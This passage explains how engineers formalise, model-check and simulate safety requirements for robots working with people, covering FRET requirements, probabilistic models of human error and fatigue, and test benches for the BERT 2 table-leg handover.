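In FRET, "immediately" means at the same time point as the trigger. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee that the real robot responds without delay. An arm that moves at half a metre per second and takes 0.4 seconds to detect the loss and stop can travel up to 20 centimetres before it stops. In a model with one time point per second, that whole movement may fall between two points. The 44 requirements with "immediately" therefore don't set a maximum response time for the robot, and engineers have to specify one elsewhere.

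The researchers had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in a requirement about finding the user's new pose, and five ticks in one about responding to a fault. A tick is one step of the model, and its length in seconds also has to be chosen. This is true even when the original requirement is written in seconds, because FRET turns "within 30 seconds" into F[0,30], which means "at some point from 0 to 30 steps from now". In the formal model of BERT 2's handover, which counts time in tenths of a second, those 30 steps would last three seconds.

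A requirement with a precise number can also fail to address the hazard it came from. Under requirement R103, the robot shall take corrective action in a "timely manner" when needed, and "timely" again became 30 seconds. But entry R103 in the hazard analysis falls under the guide word "early" and describes a robot that corrects its movement when nothing is wrong and hits the user. A 30-second limit rules out only corrections that come too late, so a robot that makes needless corrections can still satisfy the requirement.

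"High accuracy" became a probability of 0.9. The English requirement was that the robot shall detect potential collisions with the user with a high level of accuracy. FRET can express this because of a recent extension, described in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), which lets an engineer put a lower or upper bound on the chance that the robot responds in time. With *c* for "a collision threatens" and *d* for "the robot has detected it", the result is:

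P≥1 [ G(*c* → P≥0.9 [*d*]) ]

In words, the formula is "With probability 1, at every time point, if a collision threatens, then with probability at least 0.9 the robot has detected it." Chakraborty and colleagues describe the 0.9 as a limit on how likely the response has to be. Under the standard rules of this logic, however, requiring at least 0.9 here is the same as requiring 1. The inner P measures the share of possible futures, starting from the present state, in which *d* is true. Because *d* is about the present state, which all those futures have in common, the share is either 1 or 0. A robot that detects 95% of threatening collisions therefore fails the formula, even though it meets the English requirement. The threshold would matter if the response came later, for instance in P≥0.9 [X *d*], which means "with probability at least 0.9, the robot has detected it at the next time point".

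Somebody has to justify the 0.9 even in a formula where it works, because FRET can show that a number is missing but not what it should be. Both the 0.9 and the 30 seconds came from the dressing expert's experience of laboratory experiments. That is a reasonable place to start, but it is better evidence of what happens in a laboratory than of what risk is acceptable in someone's home. If a robot dresses a person twice a day and a collision threatens in one dressing out of 50, there are about 15 threatened collisions a year, and a robot that detects 90% of them misses one or two. Whether this is acceptable depends on how hard the arm can hit, how frail the user is and what other protection there is. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues want healthcare experts to take part in hazard analysis because engineers alone may not be able to judge such things.

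### Rules that no robot can follow together

Requirements that are each sensible may be impossible to satisfy together. FRET can check whether a set is realisable, meaning that some system could satisfy every requirement in it, whatever the people and surroundings do. For the aircraft, the check showed that no controller could complete the change to a hover within 10 ticks under the stated limits, but one could within 11.

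In the dressing study, the check found a conflict over confirming the user's commands:

- If a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot shall immediately confirm it.
- If a spoken command is incomplete, the robot shall use several channels, such as speech and gesture, before confirming it.

Suppose the user mumbles half a sentence, so that the command is both ambiguous and incomplete. The first rule requires the robot to confirm at that same time point. The second requires it to have used another channel first, and it may not have done so at any earlier time point. A third rule, about background noise, conflicts with the first in the same way. The second and third rules carry a probability of more than 0.9, which the check ignores, but this makes no difference here because a robot that confirms at once has no chance of following the required order.

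Chakraborty and colleagues propose replacing the first rule with a requirement that the robot use several channels before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but do not report the outcome. The new rule removes the clash, but like every "before" requirement, it is satisfied even if the robot never confirms anything. A separate requirement must therefore impose the duty to confirm, which was the point of the original rule. Part of the problem may be that "confirm" can mean either asking the user "Did you say jacket?" or accepting the answer. If the two events had separate names, the rules could let the robot ask at once but accept the answer only after also checking a gesture.

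Most of the other failures concerned the first time point. In the safety category alone, the check found four groups of requirements that no robot could satisfy from the start, timed out on two groups and crashed on one. The requirements probably fail at the start because they do not describe the robot's initial state. For example, someone might switch the robot on when the user is already wearing the jacket, and the software might count the task as complete. This would immediately break the rule that correct dressing comes before completion. Engineers can add an assumption that rules out such a start, but someone then has to make sure it is true each time the robot is switched on. Chakraborty and colleagues found similar gaps in four of the six categories and have left them for future work.

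### One requirement in three forms

Trials need a requirement as a text that an observer can apply, simulation needs it as an assertion that a monitor can test against recorded values, and model checking needs it as a formula. For the rule about losing track of the user, the three forms could look like this:

| Form | Wording | When is tracking "lost"? | How soon is "immediately"? |
|---|---|---|---|
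| Text for trials | If the robot loses track of the user, it stops at once | When the observer thinks the robot can no longer see the user | As soon as the observer would expect |
| Assertion for simulation | Within 0.5 seconds of the tracker reporting "no user", the arm moves slower than 1 cm/s | When the tracking software reports it | Within 0.5 seconds |
| Formula for model checking | G((¬*L* ∧ X *L*) → X *S*) ∧ (*L* → *S*) | When the variable *L* is true | At the same time point |

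If the tracker mistakes a coat stand for the user, it never reports "no user", so the assertion passes while the arm keeps moving. An observer in the room would record a failure, but the result for the formula depends on whether the modeller used *L* to mean the actual loss of the user or the software's report of it. The English sentence included a duty to detect the loss, which the second meaning omits. Testers can avoid this in simulation by comparing the arm's movement with the simulated person's true position, which the simulator provides. Whoever writes the assertion has to notice this choice, which is easy to get wrong, as the testers of BERT 2 did with the condition "the human is ready".

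Generating the forms automatically from one sentence removes some of these errors. Pressburger and colleagues used FRET with other tools to turn requirements into C monitors, with little or no code written by hand. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) does the same for robots that run on ROS 2, a widely used software framework. A monitor can only check events up to the present, so FRET also produces a version of each formula that refers only to the present and past: "If tracking is lost now and was not lost one step ago, motion is stopped now."

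Automatic translation preserves the logic, but engineers still have to connect *L* and *S* to real signals and choose the length of a step. If a monitor samples 100 times a second, an arm that needs 0.4 seconds to stop is still moving 39 samples after the loss, so it fails the requirement every time. The same arm can pass in a model with one step per second.

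## Model checking a task that includes a person

To check a formula such as G(*L* → *S*), engineers need a model in which *L* and *S* change over time. They can derive the robot's part of that model from its program. The person has no program, so engineers have to write their own description of how the person behaves, and that description largely determines what the check can show.

### Searching every state

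Each state of such a model describes the worker, the robot, the sensors and the clock at one moment, and transitions are the permitted steps between states. Modellers usually write a module of rules for each part of the team, such as "if the sensors report a grip, the hand starts to open", instead of listing the states one by one. A program then combines the modules into one large set of states. In *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016) modelled a home robot and a person with memory loss, with one module each for the person's movement, the robot's movement, the timing, the battery and the task.

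A much smaller model of the table-leg handover is enough to show how the search works. At each clock tick, the worker either grips the leg or does not, and may change from one tick to the next. When the sensors report a grip, the robot's hand starts to open, and one tick later it is fully open. The requirement is that the hand never becomes fully open at a tick when the worker is not gripping the leg.

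The program begins with the initial state and lists every state one step away, then every new state one step from those, and so on. It stops when it reaches a state that breaks the requirement or when it finds no new states. Here it soon finds a violation:

| Tick | Worker | Sensors | Robot's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No grip | No grip | Closed |
| 1 | Grips the leg | Grip | Starts to open |
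| 2 | Lets go | No grip | Fully open |

The leg falls even though every sensor reading was correct. No real hand opens instantly, so a faster robot can only shorten the dangerous interval. Engineers could design the hand to close again when the pull stops, or add the assumption that a worker who has gripped the leg keeps holding it for at least one more tick.

A model checker can also refute a liveness requirement, which no recording of a real handover can do. A finite-state model can run forever only by revisiting states, so the checker looks for a loop in which the team can stay without ever reaching its goal. If the sensors in the model can miss a gentle pull, the worker can pull gently, the sensors report no grip, and the hand stay closed, over and over.

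### Chance and choice

Probabilistic model checking adds numbers to the rules. Suppose a robot needs 20 time steps to fetch a part, and at each step there is a probability of 0.01 that the person gives up and leaves. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the task succeeds when *k* steps remain. Then:

*p*₀ = 1 and *p*ₖ = 0.99 × *p*ₖ₋₁, so *p*₂₀ = 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.

A realistic model has one such equation for each of its thousands of states, and the program solves them together. This kind of model, in which every step has a fixed probability, is called a Markov chain.

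If the modeller does not know how often people leave, and specifies only that the person may stay or leave at each step, the model becomes a Markov decision process, which contains choices with no assigned probability as well as random events. The model has no single probability of success, so the program computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all ways of making the choices. The lowest is 0, because the person may leave at the first step, and the highest is 1, because the person may stay to the end.

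The 0.82 is a prediction about people who leave at a known rate. The 0 means that the robot cannot guarantee success if the person is free to leave, which is true of any robot. Modelling the person's choices as unrestricted makes most liveness requirements fail, however good the design, but it is very useful for checking safety requirements. If the arm stays below its speed limit whatever the person does, engineers can rely on that result without predicting the person's behaviour.

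Modellers can also give the rate at which people leave as a range. If they watch people for 1,000 time steps and see ten of them leave, their best estimate of the rate is 0.01, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.018. The probability that the task succeeds then lies between 0.69 and 0.91. A model with the rate fixed at 0.01 gives 0.8179, which is far more precise than the evidence supports. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, list models that represent this kind of uncertainty directly among the recent extensions of the method.

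The meaning of a result also depends on whose choices the modeller left open. In the model by Morse and colleagues, the person wanders at random over a grid, while the robot may make any move within a speed limit. The model checker finds the robot moves that give the best chance of serving the person in time, and reports that chance for the least favourable starting position. The result is an upper limit on what any control program could achieve from that position, not an estimate of how well a particular program would do. If the limit is too low, the designers know before anyone writes the control program that they have to allow a higher speed or a longer service time.

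### Sampling instead of searching

Some models have too many states to search, or contain quantities such as tiredness that vary continuously. Statistical model checking simulates many random runs of such a model and counts how often the requirement holds. By a standard bound, about 740 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however many states the model has. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 18,400 runs.

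Like trials with people, this method can easily miss rare accidents. An accident that happens in one run in 10,000 has a 93% chance of never appearing in 740 runs.

Sampling also affects how modellers describe the person. A program cannot sample from choices that have no probabilities, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that sampling works best on models without such choices. Modellers who use it therefore have to give a probability to everything the person might do, even where nobody has measured one.

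### Describing a person

The simplest description of the person is a list of fixed probabilities. For a robot that plans household tasks, *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) gives a person making toast a 0.8 chance of walking to the kitchen, a 0.625 chance of picking up a slice of bread once there, and a 0.6 chance of then putting it in the toaster. Anyone can read and question these numbers. But because they are fixed, the model gives a person who has failed to pick up the bread five times the same chance of succeeding at the next attempt as someone who has just walked in.

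Other models give the person beliefs and goals, as the Brahms models of astronauts and rovers do. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reviews several from psychology. One family, Programmable User Models, represents the machine and the person's idea of it separately. A model checker can then look for states in which the two differ, for example when a worker believes a waiting robot is switched off. Larger systems such as ACT-R and Soar also simulate memory and reasoning. Soar permits only one operation at a time, so a simulated worker cannot signal to the robot while walking towards it. Neither system has the exact mathematical definition that a model checker needs. Researchers have translated parts of both, but Askarpour found the translations laborious and hard to reuse for other tasks.

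A catalogue of errors avoids questions about what goes on in the person's head. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel distinguished the visible form of an error from its cause, and listed eight forms. In the handover they could look like this:

| Form of error | Example in the handover |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The worker gives the start signal twice |
| Reversal | The worker takes hold of the leg, then answers that he or she is ready |
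| Omission | The worker never answers |
| Delay | The worker answers after the robot has stopped waiting |
| Premature action | The worker grabs the leg while the arm is still moving |
| Replacement | The worker nods instead of saying "ready" |
| Insertion | The worker adjusts a glove before taking the leg |
| Intrusion | The worker walks off to answer the phone, and the handover fails |

In Hollnagel's list, a replacement is an action that does the same job as the planned one. A nod can replace a spoken reply to a human partner, but a robot that detects only speech will treat the nod as an omission. The modeller therefore has to decide which actions have the same effect on the robot as the planned one.

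In earlier studies that Askarpour summarises, she and her colleagues wrote errors of this kind as temporal-logic formulas and added them to models of industrial cells, where an operator works beside a robot arm. A program then searched for ways the errors could lead to physical harm. In one model, each action has conditions that must hold before, during and after it, and the cell pauses if the safety condition fails during the action. The formulas contain no probabilities, so a proof covers every error in the catalogue at every moment the model allows it.

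However, this approach gives a very unlikely chain of errors the same weight as a common slip. Askarpour reports that an earlier attempt to add combined errors to a model by hand gave too many false results, and suggests that probabilities might solve this. But estimating the probabilities requires data, and she found little that was detailed enough. For example, location records from mobile phones may show that someone crossed a room, but not that they handed an object to a gripper.

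### Tired patients and busy doctors

A group at the Politecnico di Milano has combined several of these descriptions in models of hospital robots, using stochastic hybrid automata. Each automaton has a few modes, such as walking and resting, and in each mode an equation determines how quantities like fatigue or battery charge change. The timing of mode changes and the speed at which the quantities change can be random.

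Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, began with one robot leading one patient along a corridor. From a rested start, the patient's fatigue *F* after walking for *t* seconds is:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.005*t*).

*F* ranges from 0, when the patient is fully rested, to 1, when the patient is exhausted. After 15 minutes without a break, *F* is about 0.99. When the robot stops, the patient stops too and recovers at a similar rate. The robot starts, stops and recharges at random.

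In the model, the probability that the patient passes out while the robot is moving was negligible for the first five minutes and exceeded 90% after two hours. This points to a design fault, because none of the robot's rules depend on the patient's condition. Lestingi and colleagues propose that the robot should stop when the patient is too tired, which it could infer from the patient falling behind. The probabilities don't predict what would happen in a hospital, because the model's corridor is infinitely long and nobody leads a patient around for two hours.

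*Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that draws each person's rates of tiring and recovery at random, instead of giving everyone the same rates. The distributions depend on whether the person is young or elderly and healthy or sick, so two elderly patients can tire at different speeds. The researchers also compared the model's predictions with missions by a real robot.

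The group then added errors. In *Analyzing the Impact of Human Errors on Interactive Service Robotic Scenarios*, Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues gave the simulated doctors and patients five ways to depart from the plan:

- A person ignores an instruction with a fixed probability, and the robot repeats it.
- A person starts or stops something unprompted. The program draws a random number at regular intervals, and the person acts if it exceeds a threshold.
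- A person takes so long over a task that the robot gives up.
- A person who should slow down near the robot speeds up again too early. The probability of this within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*λt*), where a larger *λ* means a less patient person.
- A person collapses, with a probability that grows with fatigue.

These cover six of Hollnagel's eight forms. Repetition is missing because a simulated person who is already walking cannot start walking again, and replacement is missing because no two actions in the model do the same job.

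Users of the model give each person a profile, such as "inattentive" or "busy", which makes some of these errors more or less likely. Lestingi and colleagues tried the profiles one person at a time in three hospital missions. In the first, the robot leads a patient to a waiting room, helps a doctor fetch equipment and then takes the patient to be treated. In the second, it does similar work for two patients and two doctors.

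| Mission | Profile that differs from normal | Estimated success within the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One patient, one doctor | None | About 80% |
| | Patient prone to collapse | About 25% |
| | Inattentive patient | About 55% |
| | Doctor with little experience of robots | About 80% |
| Two patients, two doctors | None | About 80% |
| | Elderly patient prone to collapse | Just over 10% |
| | Busy doctor who is waiting for a delivery | About 75% |

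Each estimate has a margin of error of five percentage points, so the doctor being busy, as in the last row, may make no difference. Computing all 39 estimates for the three missions took about five hours.

Lestingi and colleagues chose the error rates arbitrarily because they had no recordings of people making these errors. They argue that this matters little, since they wanted to show how errors affect a design, not to predict real success rates. This defence works for only some of their comparisons. The table cannot show that collapse is a bigger problem than inattention, because that order depends on the rates they chose for each error. Comparing the same profile in different tasks is more informative. Inexperience made no difference when a doctor led the robot along a corridor, because the doctor walks at about 1.4 metres per second and the robot moves at 0.26, so the two are rarely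 close together. In the third mission, an emergency in which a doctor works right beside the robot, inexperience cut the success rate by more than 70%. This difference comes from the tasks, so it would probably remain even if the error rates changed substantially.

The models also treat each error as independent of earlier ones. If a patient ignores each instruction with probability 0.3, the chance of ignoring three in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If instead 30% of patients cannot hear the robot and the others always obey, the average rate is the same, but 30% of patients ignore all three instructions, about eleven times as many. Repeating the instruction therefore looks effective in the model even though it would not help patients who cannot hear it.

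### Letting the program choose the safety measures

Engineers usually design a controller and then check it. In controller synthesis, they describe what the controller could do in each state, and the model checker picks the actions that best meet a stated goal.

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) applied this to a cell in a British factory, where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work on the same parts. They modelled the whole cell as a Markov decision process. When the operator comes too close to the active welder, the safety controller can stop the machines and tell the operator to leave. For other hazards, it can slow the robot according to the operator's distance or limit its force. Each response has scores for disruption to production, annoyance to the operator and effort.

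The model also includes operator and equipment failures. The operator has a 0.1 probability of entering the cell while the machines are running, the range finder has a 0.05 probability of missing the entry, and an undetected entry has a 0.2 probability of leading to an accident. Multiplying these gives 0.001, or one accident by this route per thousand opportunities to enter. All three numbers are guesses, because Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from the factory. If each is half the true value, the true rate is eight per thousand.

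The researchers built seven versions of the model, adding one hazard or accident at a time, and checked how likely the team was to return from a hazardous state to a safe one without an accident. This likelihood depended heavily on the optimisation goal. When the program maximised productivity, four of the seven versions had at least one hazardous state from which an accident was certain. When it optimised the controller's interventions, the team always returned to a safe state without an accident in six of the seven.

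That second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because in a Markov decision process the program makes all the open choices, including the operator's, to suit a single goal. An operator whose moves suit the controller's goal is easier to protect than a real one. Gleirscher and Calinescu reduced the number of choices left to the operator, and point out that the controller is safe only relative to the choices that remained. They consider this acceptable because trained operators do not act maliciously, but the operator in the Tempe crash was trained and meant no harm.

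Game models solve this problem by giving the person and the robot separate sets of choices. The program looks for a strategy for the robot that works against every choice the model allows the person. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) used a probabilistic game to find the best movements for a robot that shares a space with a pedestrian. The guarantee is stronger, but it still covers only the behaviour the modellers put into the game, and games are harder to compute.

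### What modellers leave out

The welding-cell model grew from 322 states with one hazard to about 21,700 with all seven hazards and accidents. To keep it that small, Gleirscher and Calinescu gave the operator only four locations: at the table, at the shared workbench, in the cell and at the welding spot. The same state can therefore cover a hand one centimetre from the welder and a hand 40 centimetres away. The model can show whether the controller reacts when somebody reaches the welding spot, but not whether it reacts soon enough to prevent an injury.

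Every added detail multiplies the number of states, so a finer grid quickly becomes unmanageable. The game by Junges and colleagues had about 16 million states on a grid of only 8 × 8 squares. The computer took more than 20 hours to build the model and another three to analyse it.

Model checking can handle very large models when their states follow regular patterns that a program can store compactly. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a study of the Bluetooth protocol that analysed models with more than ten billion states this way. Descriptions of people tend to be less regular. Junges and colleagues' description of the pedestrian ran to more than 80,000 lines, and the software for games had no such compact storage at the time.

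Models also often leave out the person's history. In these models, the next step depends only on the present state, so anything the person remembers has to be part of that state. To represent a worker who pays less attention after a run of faultless handovers, the modeller could add a count of those handovers from 0 to 50, which multiplies the number of states by up to 51. The hospital models include fatigue, but not the carelessness that can develop when a robot has worked well for weeks. Most models omit this kind of complacency, which contributed to the Tempe crash.

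Simplification can also add behaviour that real people do not show. Junges and colleagues assume that a pedestrian avoids the nearest obstacle. Two obstacles are hardly ever exactly the same distance away in a real street, but they often are on a grid, and the model then has to leave open which one the pedestrian avoids. For larger grids, they broke these ties with a fixed rule, which made the model smaller but less faithful.

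### Learning the person from data

Modellers who cannot guess how people behave can try to learn it from recorded data. Some studies in the review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues do this in settings without robots. One extracted typical habits of diabetes patients from clinical data on insulin pumps, then used model checking to see how each habit affects blood sugar.

Learned models still depend on the modeller's choices. Junges and colleagues start with tables, learned from behaviour, that score each movement by how well it serves the pedestrian's aims. In one of their examples, turning left scores 0.53, going straight on 0.93 and turning right 0.42. A standard formula turns a score *x* into a probability proportional to e^(*x*/*τ*), where *τ* sets how random the person is. The pedestrian goes straight on with probability 0.44 when *τ* = 1 and 0.98 when *τ* = 0.1, so the same scores can describe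 someone who wanders or someone who almost always takes the best route.

*Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) describes a method for learning how much longer or shorter a worker's task becomes when the robot does a particular job at the same time. The method starts from a rough estimate, updates it with each measured task, and tracks the remaining uncertainty. These estimates are useful for planning a shift, but task times alone do not show what errors the worker makes.

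Recordings of people moving around robots are scarce. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bases its model of human movement on data from real pedestrians, which include no robot actions. The method allows for a model in which people respond to the robot, but learning one would require recordings of people with robots. Without them, the predictions assume that people walk around a robot much as they walk around each other.

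Recordings of ordinary work also contain few dangerous moments. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) avoid this problem by learning a model from a simulated driver. They simulate the driver in a simplified driving task using ACT-R, which represents perception, thought and action in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. A learning program chooses sequences of events, which can include emergencies as often as needed, feeds them to the simulated driver and records the responses. It treats two sequences as leading to the same state if the driver responds in the same way to everything that follows them. The program then tests the resulting small model with random sequences and corrects it wherever it differs from ACT-R.

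Next, a game solver looks for a control strategy that is safe against every behaviour in the small model. The last step is to run that strategy with the full ACT-R driver, because the small model may have dropped a behaviour that defeats the strategy, and to feed any failure back into the learning. Hajnorouzi and colleagues have not yet applied this correction loop in their driving study, and they cannot guarantee that it would ever settle on a final model. Even if it does, the strategy will have been tested only on ACT-R, not on human drivers.

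The Milan group instead uses data from the robot's own missions. *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, 2023) presents an algorithm that builds a new automaton of the person from this data. Engineers put the automaton back into the hospital model and repeat the check. This could in principle correct a model as people get used to the robot, but only after the change in their behaviour appears in the data.

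### How much a rough model can prove

One objection is that people are too varied and inventive for any formal model. Askarpour largely agrees, writing that a fully realistic model may not be a reasonable goal and that nobody can foresee everything a person might do. The usual reply is that a rough model can still reveal faults in a design, but whether that is enough depends on what engineers want to conclude.

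The model can reveal a fault even if it includes only one thing that real people do. In the small handover model, the leg falls when the worker lets go just as the hand opens. People sometimes let go of things, so the fault is real, and adding the worker's mood, training and eyesight to the model would not change that. The model of the robot must be right on this point, which engineers can check in the laboratory.

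A proof that an accident cannot happen has to cover every human behaviour that could cause it, so modelling a person with unrestricted choices is better here than modelling a realistic one. But an unrestricted model also produces safety violations that are physically impossible, such as a person crossing the room in one time step and appearing in front of the arm. Modellers rule these out with physical limits, such as a maximum walking speed.

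Probabilities are the hardest results to defend, because the model must have both the right behaviours and the right rates. The hospital and welding-cell figures were not based on recordings of people or measured error rates. They can help engineers compare designs if the designs rank the same when the guessed rates change, which can be tested by repeating the calculation with other rates.

The reply also does not establish how many faults a rough model reveals that people would otherwise have missed. A nurse could have pointed out that patients get tired and that a robot should wait for them. It is less obvious that an inexperienced doctor is a problem in one mission and not in another, but Lestingi and colleagues did not compare their results with an ordinary hazard analysis.

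A counterexample also shows engineers what to measure, even when nobody knows how likely it is. For BERT 2, they could record real handovers and count how often a worker's grip fails after the sensors report a pull but before the robot's hand is open. They would not need a general theory of how workers behave.

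## Testing robot software against simulated people

A counterexample from a model checker may reveal a fault in the robot, or only a mistake in the model. Engineers can find out which by running the robot's actual program in a simulated workshop, with a simulated worker who behaves as in the counterexample. They can also try thousands of other behaviours, including some too dangerous to try with a real worker. Nobody can run every possible behaviour, so the main difficulty is choosing which to try.

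### The test bench

In 2015, engineers in Bristol built a test bench for BERT 2's handover using coverage-driven verification, a method from the microchip industry. Engineers measure what the tests so far have exercised, then aim new tests at whatever is left. The bench has six parts:

| Part | What it does in the handover |
|---|---|
| Test generator | Chooses the worker's actions, such as giving the start signal, waiting or looking away |
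| Driver | Carries out these actions in the simulator, waiting for the robot where necessary |
| Simulated person | Consists of a floating head and hand that move to given positions |
| Robot code | Controls the robot, using the same 200 or so Python statements as in the real handover |
| Assertion monitors | Check each requirement during the run |
| Coverage collector | Records what the tests have exercised |

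The driver moves the simulated head and hand, simulated sensors detect them, and the robot's program receives the sensors' output. Having the test generator send readings straight to the program would be simpler, but could produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as a pull on the leg from a hand two metres away.

One of the monitors checks that the robot does not close its hand when the person is too near. It starts whenever the program calls the function that closes the robot's hand, and reads the position of the person's hand from the physics simulator. If the two hands are within five centimetres of each other, it records a failure.

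The bench measures three kinds of coverage: which lines of the program have run, which requirements the tests have triggered, and which combinations of human behaviour and robot response have occurred. The engineers listed 11 things the person might do and three ways the robot might respond, which makes 33 combinations. Thirteen of these should never occur. For example, the robot should never release the leg when the person isn't looking at it.

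Line coverage is the weakest of the three measures. A few tests can run almost every line of such a short program and still miss a fault that appears only if the worker answers just as the robot stops waiting.

### From a list of actions to a movement

The Bristol bench generates a test in two stages. The first produces a sequence of human actions, and the second draws the positions, angles and timings at random from permitted ranges.

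| Action | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Give the start signal | Sends a voice command for five seconds |
| Pause | Does nothing for two seconds |
| Wait for the robot's announcement | Waits for up to 60 seconds |
| Say "ready" | Sends a second voice command for two seconds |
| Look at the leg | Moves the head to a distance and angle drawn from the range that counts as looking |

Engineers can run the same sequence of actions many times with different numerical values, which can change the outcome. In one sequence, the person looked at the object, reached for it and pulled on it. Over 20 runs, the robot released the object 17 times and ran out of time in the other three.

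A model checker can generate the sequences. Engineers build a formal model of the handover and have the checker search for a path to a particular state, such as the robot releasing the leg. They then remove the robot's steps from the path, leaving a script for the simulated person. Mistakes in the model may make a test miss its target or leave some behaviour untested, but they do less harm than in a proof because each test result still comes from the real program.

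### Random people and people who follow the protocol

The Bristol engineers compared these scripts with random sequences of actions. In 100 random tests, the simulated person was never ready on all three sensors at once, so the requirement to release the object was never triggered. Another 100 tests forced the person to start the robot correctly, but these also never triggered the requirement. Only four tests were derived from the model, and two of them triggered it.

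This is expected in a task with several steps. If a handover needs five correct actions in order, and a random generator picks the right action a quarter of the time at each step, only one sequence in 1,024 succeeds.

One of the four model-derived tests also ended with the robot hitting the person while its hand was moving faster than 250 millimetres per second, a limit taken from an industrial standard. The hand exceeded this limit at some point in all 204 tests.

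The 100 purely random tests exposed a different fault. In two of them, the robot closed its hand while the person's hand was within five centimetres. None of the other 104 tests showed this, perhaps because a person following the protocol has little reason to reach for the object while the robot is still picking it up.

The engineers later limited the robot's joints to 0.25 radians per second, and BERT 2 stayed within that limit in every test after that. But the original limit was on the hand's speed, and the hand can still exceed it. For example, if the hand is 80 centimetres from the shoulder and 40 from the elbow, and both joints turn the same way at the maximum rate, the hand moves at 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3 metres per second, or 300 millimetres per second.

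### People with beliefs and goals

In 2016, the Bristol engineers also generated tests with belief–desire–intention agents, which are programs that choose plans based on what they believe and want. The agent for the worker may believe that the table needs another leg, and it has a plan for requesting one. If it comes to believe that it is bored, it gives up and leaves. Other agents represent the robot and its sensors. A control agent gives the worker different beliefs, and the resulting actions become a test.

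Each of the 38 beliefs could be switched on or off, which allows about 275 billion combinations. The engineers chose constraints that reduced these to 131 sequences. They then compared three ways of generating tests for the whole table assembly, in which BERT 2 hands over up to four legs, and ran 160 simulations for each method. The table gives the number of failures out of the number of tests that triggered the requirement.

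| Requirement | Random actions | Model checking | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide in time whether to release the leg | 4 of 23 | 50 of 87 | 16 of 61 |
| Release the leg if the worker is ready | 0 of 3 | 10 of 45 | 5 of 36 |
| Keep hold of the leg if the worker is not ready | 0 of 24 | 0 of 97 | 2 of 65 |
| Do not close the hand near the worker's hand | 31 of 64 | 2 of 130 | 4 of 83 |

The engineers concluded that the agents were the most effective at finding faults, because only their tests produced failures of the third requirement. But there were just two such failures, which is weak evidence. If the two had occurred at random among the 162 model-checking and agent tests that triggered the requirement, both would have come from the agents' tests about one time in six. The engineers also attribute the failures of the first three requirements to late decisions, so these two failures do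 not show that the robot dropped a leg. Random actions also produced far more failures of the fourth requirement than either of the other methods.

The agents had a clearer advantage in development effort. They took about six hours to build, compared with ten and a half for the model-checking version, and nobody had to write temporal-logic formulas to direct the search.

A second experiment used a wheeled robot that fetches food and clears the table in a flat with a small dog. Each of the three methods ran 50 simulations and found failures of every requirement. In some runs the robot collided with the dog, fell over and could not continue. A single spoken request starts each of this robot's jobs, so random requests worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. Models of the person are most useful when a fault appears only after the person has done several things in a particular order.

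### Searching for the most dangerous worker

Coverage increases by the same amount whether a new situation is harmless or dangerous. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology instead search for worker behaviour that leads to injury. Their virtual worker combines one of six ways of walking with one of six postures, and the combination can change every fifth of a second. A sequence of eight combinations lasts 1.6 seconds, and about 2.8 trillion such sequences are possible.

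The search program builds a tree of these choices and scores each outcome by how dangerous it is. If the robot touches the worker, the score is the estimated collision force divided by the permitted force for that part of the body. If the robot only comes close, the farther away it stays, the lower the score. The program more often revisits early choices that led to high scores, but it still tries new ones.

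Colleagues who had not worked on the method designed six simulated workplaces, each with a deliberate flaw. The researchers searched each workplace ten times, with up to 320 simulated sequences per search, and did the same with random sequences.

| Flaw | Guided search: average sequences (misses) | Random search: average sequences (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker can reach the robot through a feed opening | 16 (0) | 37 (0) |
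| Worker can walk round the sensor mat | 132 (1) | 203 (4) |
| Speed limit protects the arms but not the head | 83 (0) | 116 (1) |
| Robot stops too late after the worker crosses a light curtain | 15 (0) | 29 (0) |
| Worker in one robot's zone can reach the other robot | 69 (0) | 174 (2) |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 (0) | 71 (0) |

The guided search missed the flaw in one of 60 attempts, and the random search missed it in seven. In its one miss, the guided search kept returning to a collision just below the force limit. It can also get stuck in a workplace with several flaws, finding the same hazard repeatedly.

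The Karlsruhe researchers also looked for dangerous mistakes in the order of work. In their example, a worker fetches parts for a robot, and a driverless vehicle carries the finished ones away. Four actions over six steps allow 4,096 sequences, but only 266 are physically possible, since the worker can't put down a part before picking it up. The program first tries the sequences with the fewest mistakes, such as skipping a step or swapping two. It then takes the riskiest sequences and varies the worker's walking speed and where the worker puts the part, to see whether the danger increases.

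With 500 simulations, the guided search found 34 hazardous orders on average, compared with 27 for random search. With 300, both found about 17. The hazardous orders found by the guided search were slightly closer to the normal order, averaging 2.6 mistakes instead of 3.0. This is useful because a worker is more likely to make two mistakes than four.

### Searching for varied failures

A search for the worst case often finds something designers already know. For example, when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the worst case is that they keep pushing the wrong way. Two researchers at the University of Southern California instead wanted to know how much error such a robot can tolerate in different situations.

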